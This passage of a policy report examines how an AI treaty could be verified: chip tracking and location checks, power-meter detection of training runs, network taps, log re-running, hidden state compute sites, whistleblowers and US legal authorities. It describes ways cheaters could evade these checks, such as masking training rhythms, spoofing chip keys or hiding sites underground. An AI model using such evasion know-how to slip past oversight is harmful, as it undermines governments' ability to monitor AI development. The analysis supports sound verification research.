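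### Smuggling and location checks

The best evidence on how well governments can track chips comes from the American attempt to keep the most advanced ones out of China, and it is discouraging. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country, a range that shows how uncertain the scale of smuggling is. Even 100,000 could supply a hundred secret clusters of 1,000 chips, each of which could exceed the 10^24 limit within a month.

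Finding chips has been harder under export controls than it would be under a treaty, because China's government had no reason to help enforce the controls and nobody tracked each chip from the factory. If China wanted to keep its promise under a treaty, its police would be looking for the same chips as American inspectors.

Tracking would still have to be extremely accurate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023. A thousand chips would be about one in 4,000 of that year's shipments. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of chips that escape monitoring, so accounting for 99% of all chips isn't enough.

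A chip could also help prove its own location. A server sends it a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and a smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server.

The weak point of a location check is the private key, a secret number inside the chip that it uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another computer near the server, and that computer could then answer for a chip on the other side of the world. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand a determined state. They estimated in 2024 that good location checks were two to four years away. A year later, Scher and colleagues wrote that existing chips lacked the necessary software and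 that owners could decline to install it. They suggest bundling it with security updates. That would probably work on a careless business but not on a government.

### Telling training apart from ordinary use

Even if inspectors find every chip, they must still check what the chips are doing, because the draft lets people keep running existing models. Training and inference use much the same arithmetic, but the timing differs. In training, all the chips process a batch of data, work out how to correct the model's parameters, share their corrections, update the model and start again. A large run repeats this cycle for weeks, whereas chips that serve customers work whenever requests arrive.

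Measuring the current a chip draws can show whether it is training an AI model. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier trained on recordings of some of the models then distinguished training from everything else with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. The step in which the chip updates the parameters seems to be particularly easy to recognise.

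That method needs a fast sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the same rhythm in a whole site's power use, which requires only a meter that reads at least twice a second. In simulations, this approach caught at least 96% of training runs whose operator made no effort to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

They also tried eight ways of hiding a run. The only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each cycle so much that the rhythm disappeared. This hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model this way, which would turn a month on 1,000 chips into two to four months.

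These are good results for such a cheap device, but they come from simulated power data, and a real site runs many jobs at once. The day-long test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so inspectors who used it every day on 1,000 honest sites would wrongly flag about one a day. The meter would be more useful for choosing which sites to inspect than for proving a breach. It might also become less useful if developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that training attempting tasks, which is inference, and only occasionally updates its parameters.

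Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A chatbot's answer is only a few kilobytes of text, so customers would notice little. But groups that train a model together have to exchange corrections for all its parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which would take 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. In ordinary training, chips make this exchange every few seconds or minutes.

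Inspectors could enforce this rule with existing network equipment and cameras, without seeing the company's code. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that it could block services that send images or video, and that developers keep finding ways to train with less communication. A group of 128 chips could also break the training limits without exchanging any data with other groups. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, it could pass the 10^23 limit on further training in 23 days and the 10^24 limit on new models in seven and a half months. Much smaller groups would fix this but would make it hard to run the biggest existing models.

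### What on-chip security, network taps and re-running can prove

More detailed checks rely on the company declaring what its chips did. Baker and colleagues, who reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts, break the inspectors' task into four questions:

- Did the chips really do the declared work?
- Was that work legal?
- Did the declared chips do anything else?
- Does anyone have undeclared clusters?

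A cheater needs to beat the inspectors on only one of these. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could eventually address all four. Three are technical and use security features in the chips, taps on the network, or physical sensors combined with re-running. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

**On-chip security** would give the most direct evidence. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could record which code and data produced each result and sign the record with the chip's private key. The signed record would prove what the chip did, as long as nobody had tampered with the chip. But the evidence would come from a chip that the suspected company or state kept in its own building and might have made itself. Security features also have a poor history. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an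 Intel security module that had a high-level certification.

**Network taps** are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can check whether it fits the work a company declared. If the company says it was answering customers' questions but the sample contains corrections to a model's parameters, it has lied. Inspectors can add taps to existing chips, but the best ones would have to sit on the connections inside a server, so manufacturers would need to redesign the server. Taps are also useless on encrypted traffic unless the company shares the key.

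**Re-running** tests the company's log. During training, a developer regularly saves a copy of the model. Inspectors pick two consecutive copies, load the earlier one onto chips they trust, train it on the data recorded in the log, and check whether the result approximately matches the later copy. If a company has invented 10% of its log, 30 random checks have a 96% chance of including an invented part (1 − 0.9^30). Researchers don't yet know how to catch every log carefully designed to pass.

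A successful re-run proves that the declared work happened, but not that the chips did nothing else. To check for other work, inspectors would have to use power meters or other sensors to compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done in the same time. There will always be a gap between the two. For example, chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so they can perform 50% more operations than the job strictly needs.

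If inspectors could account for only 99% of the work at a site with 100,000 chips, the other 1,000 chips could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in a month. To be sure that the site hadn't exceeded the limit within a year, inspectors would have to account for the work of all but about 80 chips, or 99.92% of the total. Baker and colleagues don't promise that level of accuracy for their methods, which they designed for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months perform about four times as many operations as the treaty allows. The methods would suit an agreement that limited only the very largest training runs much better than one with a limit as low as 10^24.

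### Checking the work without seeing it

Logs, code and saved models are among a company's most valuable secrets, so Harack and colleagues would examine them only in a neutral data centre that both governments have checked. In their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, they deliberately make the problem hard by assuming that developers can train across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency and that algorithms improve quickly.

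A company could still cheat by bringing the wrong files to the data centre. To prevent this, Harack and colleagues use cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short code calculated from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the code, but changing even one character of the file changes the code. While its chips are running, the company hands over commitments to its programs, data and results. Later it brings the files, and computers at the neutral data centre check that they match the commitments before testing whether the work was legal.

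The commitments could come either from security features in the chips or from devices on the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes such a network device, called a Secure Gateway Device, but the design is still only a schematic. The method also shifts much of the trust to the neutral data centre. Each government would have to believe that the other hadn't hidden anything in its chips, and inspectors can't fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it.

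### How soon the tools could be ready

Most of the estimates below come from Scher and Thiergart. The two- to five-year figure for on-chip security comes from an earlier study that Scher and colleagues cite.

| Tool | State in 2026 | Estimated time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical inspections | Usable now | Under a year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Possible with existing equipment | Under a year |
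| Power monitoring | Tested on single chips and in simulations | Under two years, if inspectors first see the code and measure approved work |
| Re-running logged work | Partly worked out, with no trusted data centre to do it in | One to five years |
| Location checks | Possible in principle, but the keys may not be secure | Two to four years |
| Network taps and tamper-proof enclosures | Early designs | Two to five years |
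| On-chip security that can resist a state | Existing versions are probably breakable | Two to five years, then more time to replace or refit chips |

These periods start when somebody begins serious work. For on-chip security, that work had hardly begun by late 2025, when Scher and colleagues found no significant progress since the original estimate. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about devices outside the chip, which they think might take as little as several months to design, build and install. That may be possible for a simple device at a few sites, but Baker and colleagues expect that accurate monitoring could require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

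Replacing chips would be by far the most expensive option. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million new H100s would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could instead refit existing chips in one to two years, if governments already knew where the chips were. Governments therefore have a good reason to start the register before they agree on what to ban.

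Until secure chips can be used to verify what is running, governments can instead have inspectors enter the buildings that house the chips and read the code. The draft treaty takes this approach, and it requires the owner to switch the chips off where inspectors still can't be sure.

But the draft allows special treatment for sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence facilities, which could rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. The automated checks don't work yet, so a government could spend the first few years of the treaty training a forbidden model at a military site it had declared. To prevent this, the United States and China would have to either let each other's inspectors into those sites or keep the chips there switched off, and neither country will want to do either.

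## Could a secret project or a small team escape detection?

Checks on declared sites would not detect secret work done elsewhere. A government could hide a programme with thousands of chips and hundreds of staff, or a few researchers could look for better algorithms on hardware that fits in a spare room. The government would have much more to hide, but it would also control the local police who might otherwise investigate.

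### A hidden state programme

Cooling equipment is the easiest part of a large data centre to spot from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has chillers that look like a hospital's. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning and use no more electricity than many mid-size businesses.

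Those results are for owners who weren't hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out a state concealing a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site might be on the seabed or in a mine. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site with 100,000 is technically feasible but would make sense only if secrecy mattered above all, because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. Repairs are much easier underground, and construction is easier to hide there because it can pass for mining, though the finished site may be easier to find than an underwater one. A hidden site wouldn't have to use the public grid. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much.

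A hidden site also needs chips whose absence nobody will notice. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, estimating in *Introducing Plan A* that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A comment under the group's forum post *additional research for plan a* quotes an estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before a deal, it could probably obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects.

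That range is about 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. If each chip were as powerful as an H100, even 20,000 would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 35 hours, and could match Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute in about three months. Finding 98.5% of chips is therefore not enough to stop a determined government, unless other evidence exposes the project after it starts.

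A state could also spread its chips over many small sites and link them over the internet. The draft treaty forbids this, but it lets anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, so the owner of each site could deny being part of a larger operation. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes an extra limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory per unmonitored site. By its estimate, this would nearly double a cheater's costs and require five times as many sites. A secret frontier-scale run would then need tens of thousands of sites, and any technician who visited one could report it.

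*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) gives a much lower number, about 130 sites of 16 chips each, for a run of 10^26 FLOP by a cheater who can wait two years. The difference probably comes mostly from how large a model the cheater wants, and how soon. The paper chooses two years because of a rule for the longest training run worth starting:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

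The three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. If a training run takes longer than T, somebody who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake it. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. If computing power per dollar grew by only 6% a year, efficiency by 50% and spending by 3%, T would be about two years. A ban that slowed progress would therefore make long secret training runs more worthwhile.

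### A small team with few chips

A small team couldn't train a frontier model, but it might discover a method that greatly reduces the computing power needed to train one. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and worked out from the original papers how much computing power each had taken. About half were possible with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, half the number the draft treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored. Google's researchers developed the transformer on a machine with less than a tenth the power of one H100.

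These figures leave out failed experiments, which papers seldom report, as well as post-training and anything companies kept secret. The requirements are also rising. On the trend Barnett found, a typical innovation would take around 1,000 H100s by 2028. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully and look for ideas they could test with little compute.

A small team could also find a good idea without knowing how well it works, because small experiments can understate the benefit at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared how much computation small transformers and small LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, needed to reach the same loss. The transformer needed 7.9 times less for an easy target and 29 times less for a harder one. Extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2023, the advantage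 of an early transformer grows to 352 times. The paper could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Two changes that help more at large scale, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data, together contributed a factor of about 1,300, while everything else it counted contributed a factor of 2.6.

A team with a few chips could therefore test an idea as important as the transformer, see a modest improvement and drop the idea. Scher adds that practitioners often see ideas do well in small experiments and then fail in large ones. A limit on chips would slow the search for better algorithms as well as their use.

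This is only partly reassuring, because chips have improved so much. Gundlach and colleagues' calculation uses 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the 2023 scale, which 16 H100s can reach in about 23 days. The draft treaty would require approval for a run that size, but nobody would be monitoring those chips. A team could use them to test roughly one idea a month at a scale where, by this calculation, the transformer's advantage was already enormous. It couldn't test ideas at the scale of GPT-5, which used thousands of times more computation. The calculation is also uncertain, because it extrapolates from models with fewer than 30 million parameters and covers nothing after 2023.

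The team would then need far more chips to exploit its discovery. Scher would have inspectors check the code of training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods, so the team couldn't simply use a commercial data centre. A secret state programme with 20,000 hidden chips could use the method without any such review, so it would gain a great deal from a discovery made by a few clever people with 16 chips.

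Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large effort. They concede it might miss a few researchers using ordinary computers to develop AI that doesn't rely on machine learning.

### How many researchers matter?

The number of people worth watching depends on how much skill a secret project would need. Scher and colleagues collect these estimates:

- Fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge amount of computing power to build a frontier model, according to David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI laboratory.
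- About 5,000 people work in technical jobs at the top AI companies.
- About 70,000 attend the leading AI conferences.
- Around a million work for the main chip companies, though only a few thousand of them may be crucial researchers.
- Tens of millions know at least the technical basics of AI.

Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. Governments could keep at least rough track of that many people, but the figure applies only if people do the research.

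The assumption that a secret project needs human experts is weakening. Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026, and METR thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed the warning threshold for automated research. Neither finding shows that AI can run a secret project alone. But Scher argues that once AI is good enough at research, a cheater will need only chips, and a list of human experts will be of little use.

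AI systems that do research would also be harder to find than human researchers, because anyone with the weights can copy them. Running a model takes much less memory than training it, so DeepSeek-V3, stored at one byte per parameter, fits on 16 H100s. Nobody expects DeepSeek-V3 to replace a research team, but a stolen or published model that could do so would fit on the same unmonitored chips if it were of similar size.

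Scher suggests several defences. Governments could forbid training models that are good at AI research, for example by limiting code to 5% of the training data and testing the resulting models. They could keep the weights of capable models from spreading, allow monitored chips to run only approved models, and screen what people ask those models to do. Reading everything an AI writes raises fewer legal objections than reading a scientist's messages. But the limit on code wouldn't affect models that already exist, and governments can't screen requests to models running on hidden chips.

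AIs doing research would still need chips for their experiments, and specialists disagree about how much a shortage would hold them back. If it held them back a lot, the secret project would remain slow however many copies it ran. If not, a ban would have to start before models capable of this research spread. In its post, the AI Futures Project also favours an early start, because covert projects become much more worrying once AI is doing most of the research.

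### Whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project, or deliver its equipment, may be the best source of evidence about it. Article X of the draft treaty would protect anyone who in good faith reported hidden chips or banned research, including contractors, suppliers and public officials. It would cancel any secrecy agreement that prevented such reports, and members would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

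The article doesn't offer whistleblowers money, since governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their country. Scher favours rewards more and points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state programme wouldn't pay penalties, so other governments would have to fund the rewards.

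*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. At least 87% seemed to act partly for moral reasons. Money played a part in 27% of cases, although it was rarely on offer. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation. In a secret government laboratory, doing so would probably alert the people concealing the project.

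Most whistleblowers in the sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years, long enough to train several models. The sample includes only successful whistleblowers, nearly three-quarters of the cases happened in the United States, and many involved private companies. The sample therefore can't show how often people keep quiet, or what an engineer in a Chinese military laboratory would do.

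**An illustration.** Suppose that each insider has a 1% chance of reporting the project in any year, and that each decides independently. The 1% is invented. With n insiders, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is

1 − 0.99^n

For a research staff of 200 people, this is 87%. If a government replaced 180 of them with AI, the figure would fall to 18%.

Insiders probably wouldn't decide independently, however. They have the same employer and hear the same rumours, and the government may have chosen them all for their loyalty. Suppose the whole staff is equally likely to be loyal or uneasy. If they are loyal, each person has a 0.1% chance of reporting, and if they are uneasy, each has a 1.9% chance. The average is still 1%, but the chance of exposure for 200 people falls from 87% to 58%. If fear cut everyone's chance of reporting to 0.1%, the chance of exposure would fall to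 18%, the same as for 20 people in the original example. A frightening experiment could have the opposite effect and make many people want to report it in the same week.

Only people who understand what they are working on can report it. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union still learned about it from spies.

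### Interviews, search warrants and intelligence

Article IX of the draft requires every member to create or empower a national agency to control research. The agency would get to know researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules to them and punish violations. It would also give people who accidentally made a banned discovery a secure way to hand it over. The agency would work best against a small team, because local officials would know the field and could call the police. It would be little help against a secret programme run by its own government, which it might be protecting.

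The article therefore gives foreign officials a role too. The United States and China could interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interview to prevent misconduct, but its presence might also stop an honest researcher from talking.

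Scher would support research into lie detectors as an additional check. The CIA and the National Security Agency use them on staff, but scientists haven't established that they are reliable. If officials tested 50,000 researchers, 50 of them cheating, with a machine that caught 80% of cheats and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else, it would flag 40 cheats and about 2,500 innocent people. Being flagged might therefore justify another interview but certainly not an arrest.

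Search warrants could produce much better evidence, since researchers usually write down their ideas and results. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches of buildings, files and computers. Inspectors would still need to know where to look, because the draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, far too few to find hidden sites at random.

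Inspectors would have to rely on intelligence agencies to locate most secret sites. These agencies can search financial records for unusual hiring or chip rentals, intercept communications and recruit informants, all without the suspect's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. They suggest that countries with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones. Under an American-Chinese treaty, those countries would often have to trust American or Chinese intelligence.

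Public sources would help inspectors find people who aren't trying very hard to hide. Some academics might publish banned work because they oppose the ban. The International Atomic Energy Agency already reads scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and inspectors could do the same for AI. Missing papers can also be a clue. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that this probably meant a bomb project. Under an AI ban most researchers would stop publishing such work, so missing papers would be less revealing than several specialists leaving their jobs without anyone knowing where they had gone.

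War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that, in verification generally, better analysis catches more cheating but also reveals more unrelated secrets. Limiting what inspectors may learn protects those secrets but leaves doubts that opponents of the treaty can use to demand more checks. Interviewers would face this problem as soon as they asked a military scientist to account for the past two years.

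### What watching researchers would cost

Monitoring tens of thousands of people would mean watching many who had done nothing wrong, including some who left AI years ago. The draft by Scher and colleagues mentions only people's employment, but the version of Article IX on the If Anyone Builds It website would monitor their whereabouts too. A government could easily turn such a system on its critics. Scher warns of political repression and the suppression of legitimate research, and considers whistleblower programmes among the least invasive options. Students might also avoid useful fields close to the banned ones, such as AI safety, if entering them meant years of surveillance.

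Governments could reduce the need for surveillance by giving AI researchers other work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work to give them less reason to sell their skills. AI researchers who lost their jobs to a ban could get similar help, though matching their salaries would be expensive.

A criminal ban might also shrink the field even if most researchers were never monitored. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to want legal, paid work, and suggest that governments start by regulating research funding and publication, which are easier to control than private thought. Investors would leave too. Scher informally estimates that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement. If progress were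 proportional to effort, a fall to 10% would mean that a year of algorithmic progress took ten years, and the treaty's compute limits would weaken much more slowly.

That is a good argument for light monitoring of ordinary researchers while research still takes many people. It doesn't apply to a government that exempts its own secret programme from the law, and it would be much weaker if a few people willing to break the law could have AI do the rest of the work.

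## What could US agencies do under existing law?

Inspecting laboratories, questioning researchers and switching off chips all require legal authority. American officials already have some, because Congress has given presidents broad powers over industry and trade. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from 2024, concludes that those powers could not support a full licensing system for making AI chips, training frontier models and releasing them. A ban would need even more authority than licensing.

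Two events have since weakened the government's position. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI, which had made the boldest use of these powers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs. The ruling makes it riskier for any president to base a major policy on a broadly worded statute.

### The Defense Production Act

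Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry for national defence. It has since widened "national defense" to cover many kinds of emergency. Most of the Act is temporary, and those parts lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Section 2004 of a spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), extends them only to 11 December 2026. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that Trump signed the bill on 2 September, so the Act is in force as of 5 December. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, so it will probably do so again.

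Section 705 of the Defense Production Act is the most useful part of the law for verification. It lets the government demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and inspect a company's records and premises. The Biden administration used it to make developers report their largest training runs, how they protected the model weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models misbehave. The Commerce Department could use it again to collect most of the records that a ban's inspectors would want.

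Nobody challenged those reports in court before Trump ended them, so the power is untested. Critics argued that the Act is about production, not restriction, an argument the Institute for Law & AI considers weak. A better objection is that officials have mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry. Their last survey of the AI industry was in 1994. A ban would need reports for years, and a judge might doubt that Congress intended that. Still, a demand for information would be much easier to defend than an order to stop work.

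To stop AI development under the Defense Production Act, a president would have to use Title I. It lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers, and allocate materials and facilities as national defence requires. Officials could in theory reserve AI chips for companies that met safety conditions, or order other companies to do different work first. The Institute for Law & AI says this would be unprecedented. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Cold War. The first Trump administration used it in April 2020 to keep scarce masks and gloves in the United States. Otherwise, officials used Title I during the COVID-19 pandemic mainly to increase production of masks and ventilators, not to stop companies from making things.

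The government could also fill a data centre with its own computing work. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 100,000 chips would cost about $1.75 billion a year (100,000 × 24 × 365 × $2). The government could afford to do this at a few sites but not across the industry, and it would have to explain why national defence required the work.

Trump's most recent use of the Act fits the older pattern. In October 2026 the administration turned to it to raise fuel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act by five years, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* explains. But the version published by the U.S. Congress would also limit any control over the general civilian distribution of a material to one year, plus up to 180 days, and a ban on AGI would have to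 last much longer.

Section 708 may be more practical. It lets companies make voluntary agreements, subject to the president's approval, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for carrying those agreements out. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that companies could use it to pause or pace the growth of their training runs. This is no longer far-fetched, since OpenAI and Anthropic have recently publicly discussed shared measures for pacing AI. The section has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Its weakness is that companies can refuse to join.

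### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) gives the president more direct control. After declaring a national emergency, the president may investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

To enforce a ban, a president could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop American companies from renting chips to foreign developers, or from doing business with a foreign company that was training an illegal model. The Biden administration relied on the Act for a proposed rule that would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers and report training runs that could produce dangerous models.

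The Act works less well against an American company training a model in Texas. The threat has to come wholly or substantially from abroad. A president could point to Chinese AI, but would then have to explain why stopping American training was the remedy. Government lawyers might argue that every frontier company has foreign investors, customers or suppliers, so foreigners have an interest in much of its property.

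That argument became harder to win on 20 February 2026, when six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. Three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, under which Congress "must speak clearly", in Lawfare's words, before a president takes action of great economic and political significance. These three justices saw no exception to the doctrine for emergencies, and they counted it against Trump that no president had used the Act for tariffs before. The other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the question.

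The ruling doesn't settle whether courts would uphold an AI ban under the Act. The Act never mentions tariffs, but it does include the word "prohibit", so courts would probably uphold an order against foreign deals. They would probably strike down an order to stop all frontier training in the United States, because it would be at least as large a policy as the tariffs, it would have no precedent, and the Court described the Act's powers as aimed at foreign actors and at Americans "engaged in foreign commerce".

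IEEPA also exempts information and informational materials. Nobody knows whether courts would put model weights in that category.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 appears to grant stronger powers. In a war or national emergency, it lets the president close or take over devices that emit certain radio frequencies and could help with navigation at distances beyond five miles. Congress had in mind radio transmitters that might guide enemy aircraft, but read literally, the section might cover most computers. The government has never used it this way, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks the government is unlikely to start with AI.

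### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that exporters can't send abroad, or to certain countries, without a licence. The list includes advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment. The bureau can also inspect exporters' records and seek criminal charges.

The Bureau of Industry and Security can act quickly. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence, with immediate effect, for sales of certain chips to China and Russia. That October it restricted such chips more generally. Nvidia then modified its chips to comply with the rules and sold the new versions to China until the bureau banned those too in October 2023. Export controls can stop a particular shipment, but a company with good engineers can look for ways to design chips that the rules don't cover.

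In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. Another president could bring it back, but export rules generally don't apply to software that its owner has published, so they would do little about open-weight models.

None of this stops an American company from training a model in the United States. It could complicate training, however, because showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export. If the bureau added unpublished training methods to its control list, companies would need licences to share them with some of their own foreign researchers.

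### Consumer protection, securities law and foreign investment

Under section 6(b) of its founding act, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to answer detailed questions without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent such orders to five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about their partnerships and investments. It could use the same power to ask how many chips each company has and what it uses them for. The answers can include confidential business information, but the FTC would have to rely mostly on what the companies told it.

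The FTC can also sue over "unfair or deceptive" practices under section 5. Its settlements have required companies to accept outside audits and sometimes to delete models developed from illegally collected data.

But a practice is unfair only if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Unemployment harms people as workers rather than as consumers, and if AI made goods cheaper by replacing workers, a court would count the lower prices as a benefit. The danger of losing control of AI fits the test better, but the FTC would have to persuade a judge that the injury was likely. The Institute for Law & AI sees section 5 as a stopgap at best.

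Securities law is becoming more relevant as AI companies prepare to sell shares to the public. Anthropic disclosed a confidential filing for a share listing on 2 June 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). A listed company must tell investors about significant risks, and executives who lie can face prosecution. These rules would reveal large investments in chips and training, but they might not reveal a secret training run on 2,000 chips, which could cost only a few million dollars. Once a ban existed, though, investors would consider even a run that small important, because breaking the ban could destroy the company.

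Employees are probably a better source than the filings. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids companies, including private ones, from using secrecy agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations. In 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. The rule leaves a large gap, because dangerous research may not be a securities violation if the company hasn't deceived investors.

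Foreign-investment review is narrower still, because it applies only when a company takes foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States examines foreign purchases of American businesses and can recommend that the president block or reverse them. Presidents blocked six purchases between 2012 and the publication of the Institute for Law & AI's memo. Most involved Chinese investors, and three of the targets were in the chip industry. The committee can also demand safeguards in return for approval, so it could require a frontier company to accept monitoring before taking foreign money.

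Investors also have some rights against the committee. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company forced to sell its wind farms, had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it.

Finally, federal contracts could require AI companies to accept audits or forbid them to train models above a certain size. They might even forbid contractors to do business with companies that refuse. The Institute for Law & AI expects courts to accept such conditions, but that may be optimistic, because several appeals courts ruled against President Biden's attempt to require COVID-19 vaccination through federal contracts. A company could also avoid the conditions by giving up its government work, which would be expensive but possible for one with billions in other revenue.

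### The June 2026 executive order

The Trump administration took a cautious step towards testing frontier models on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security were in charge, working through bodies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking. The secretaries had to create classified tests of a model's hacking ability and decide what score would make it a "covered frontier model".

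Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in the law firm Wiley's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. A company could therefore release a model even if the NSA found it alarming.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, was already doing similar work. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, reports that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test their models before release for national security risks, including help with hacking and biological weapons. The new assessments may build on these tests. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, Google and Microsoft had agreed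 the month before the order to provide access.

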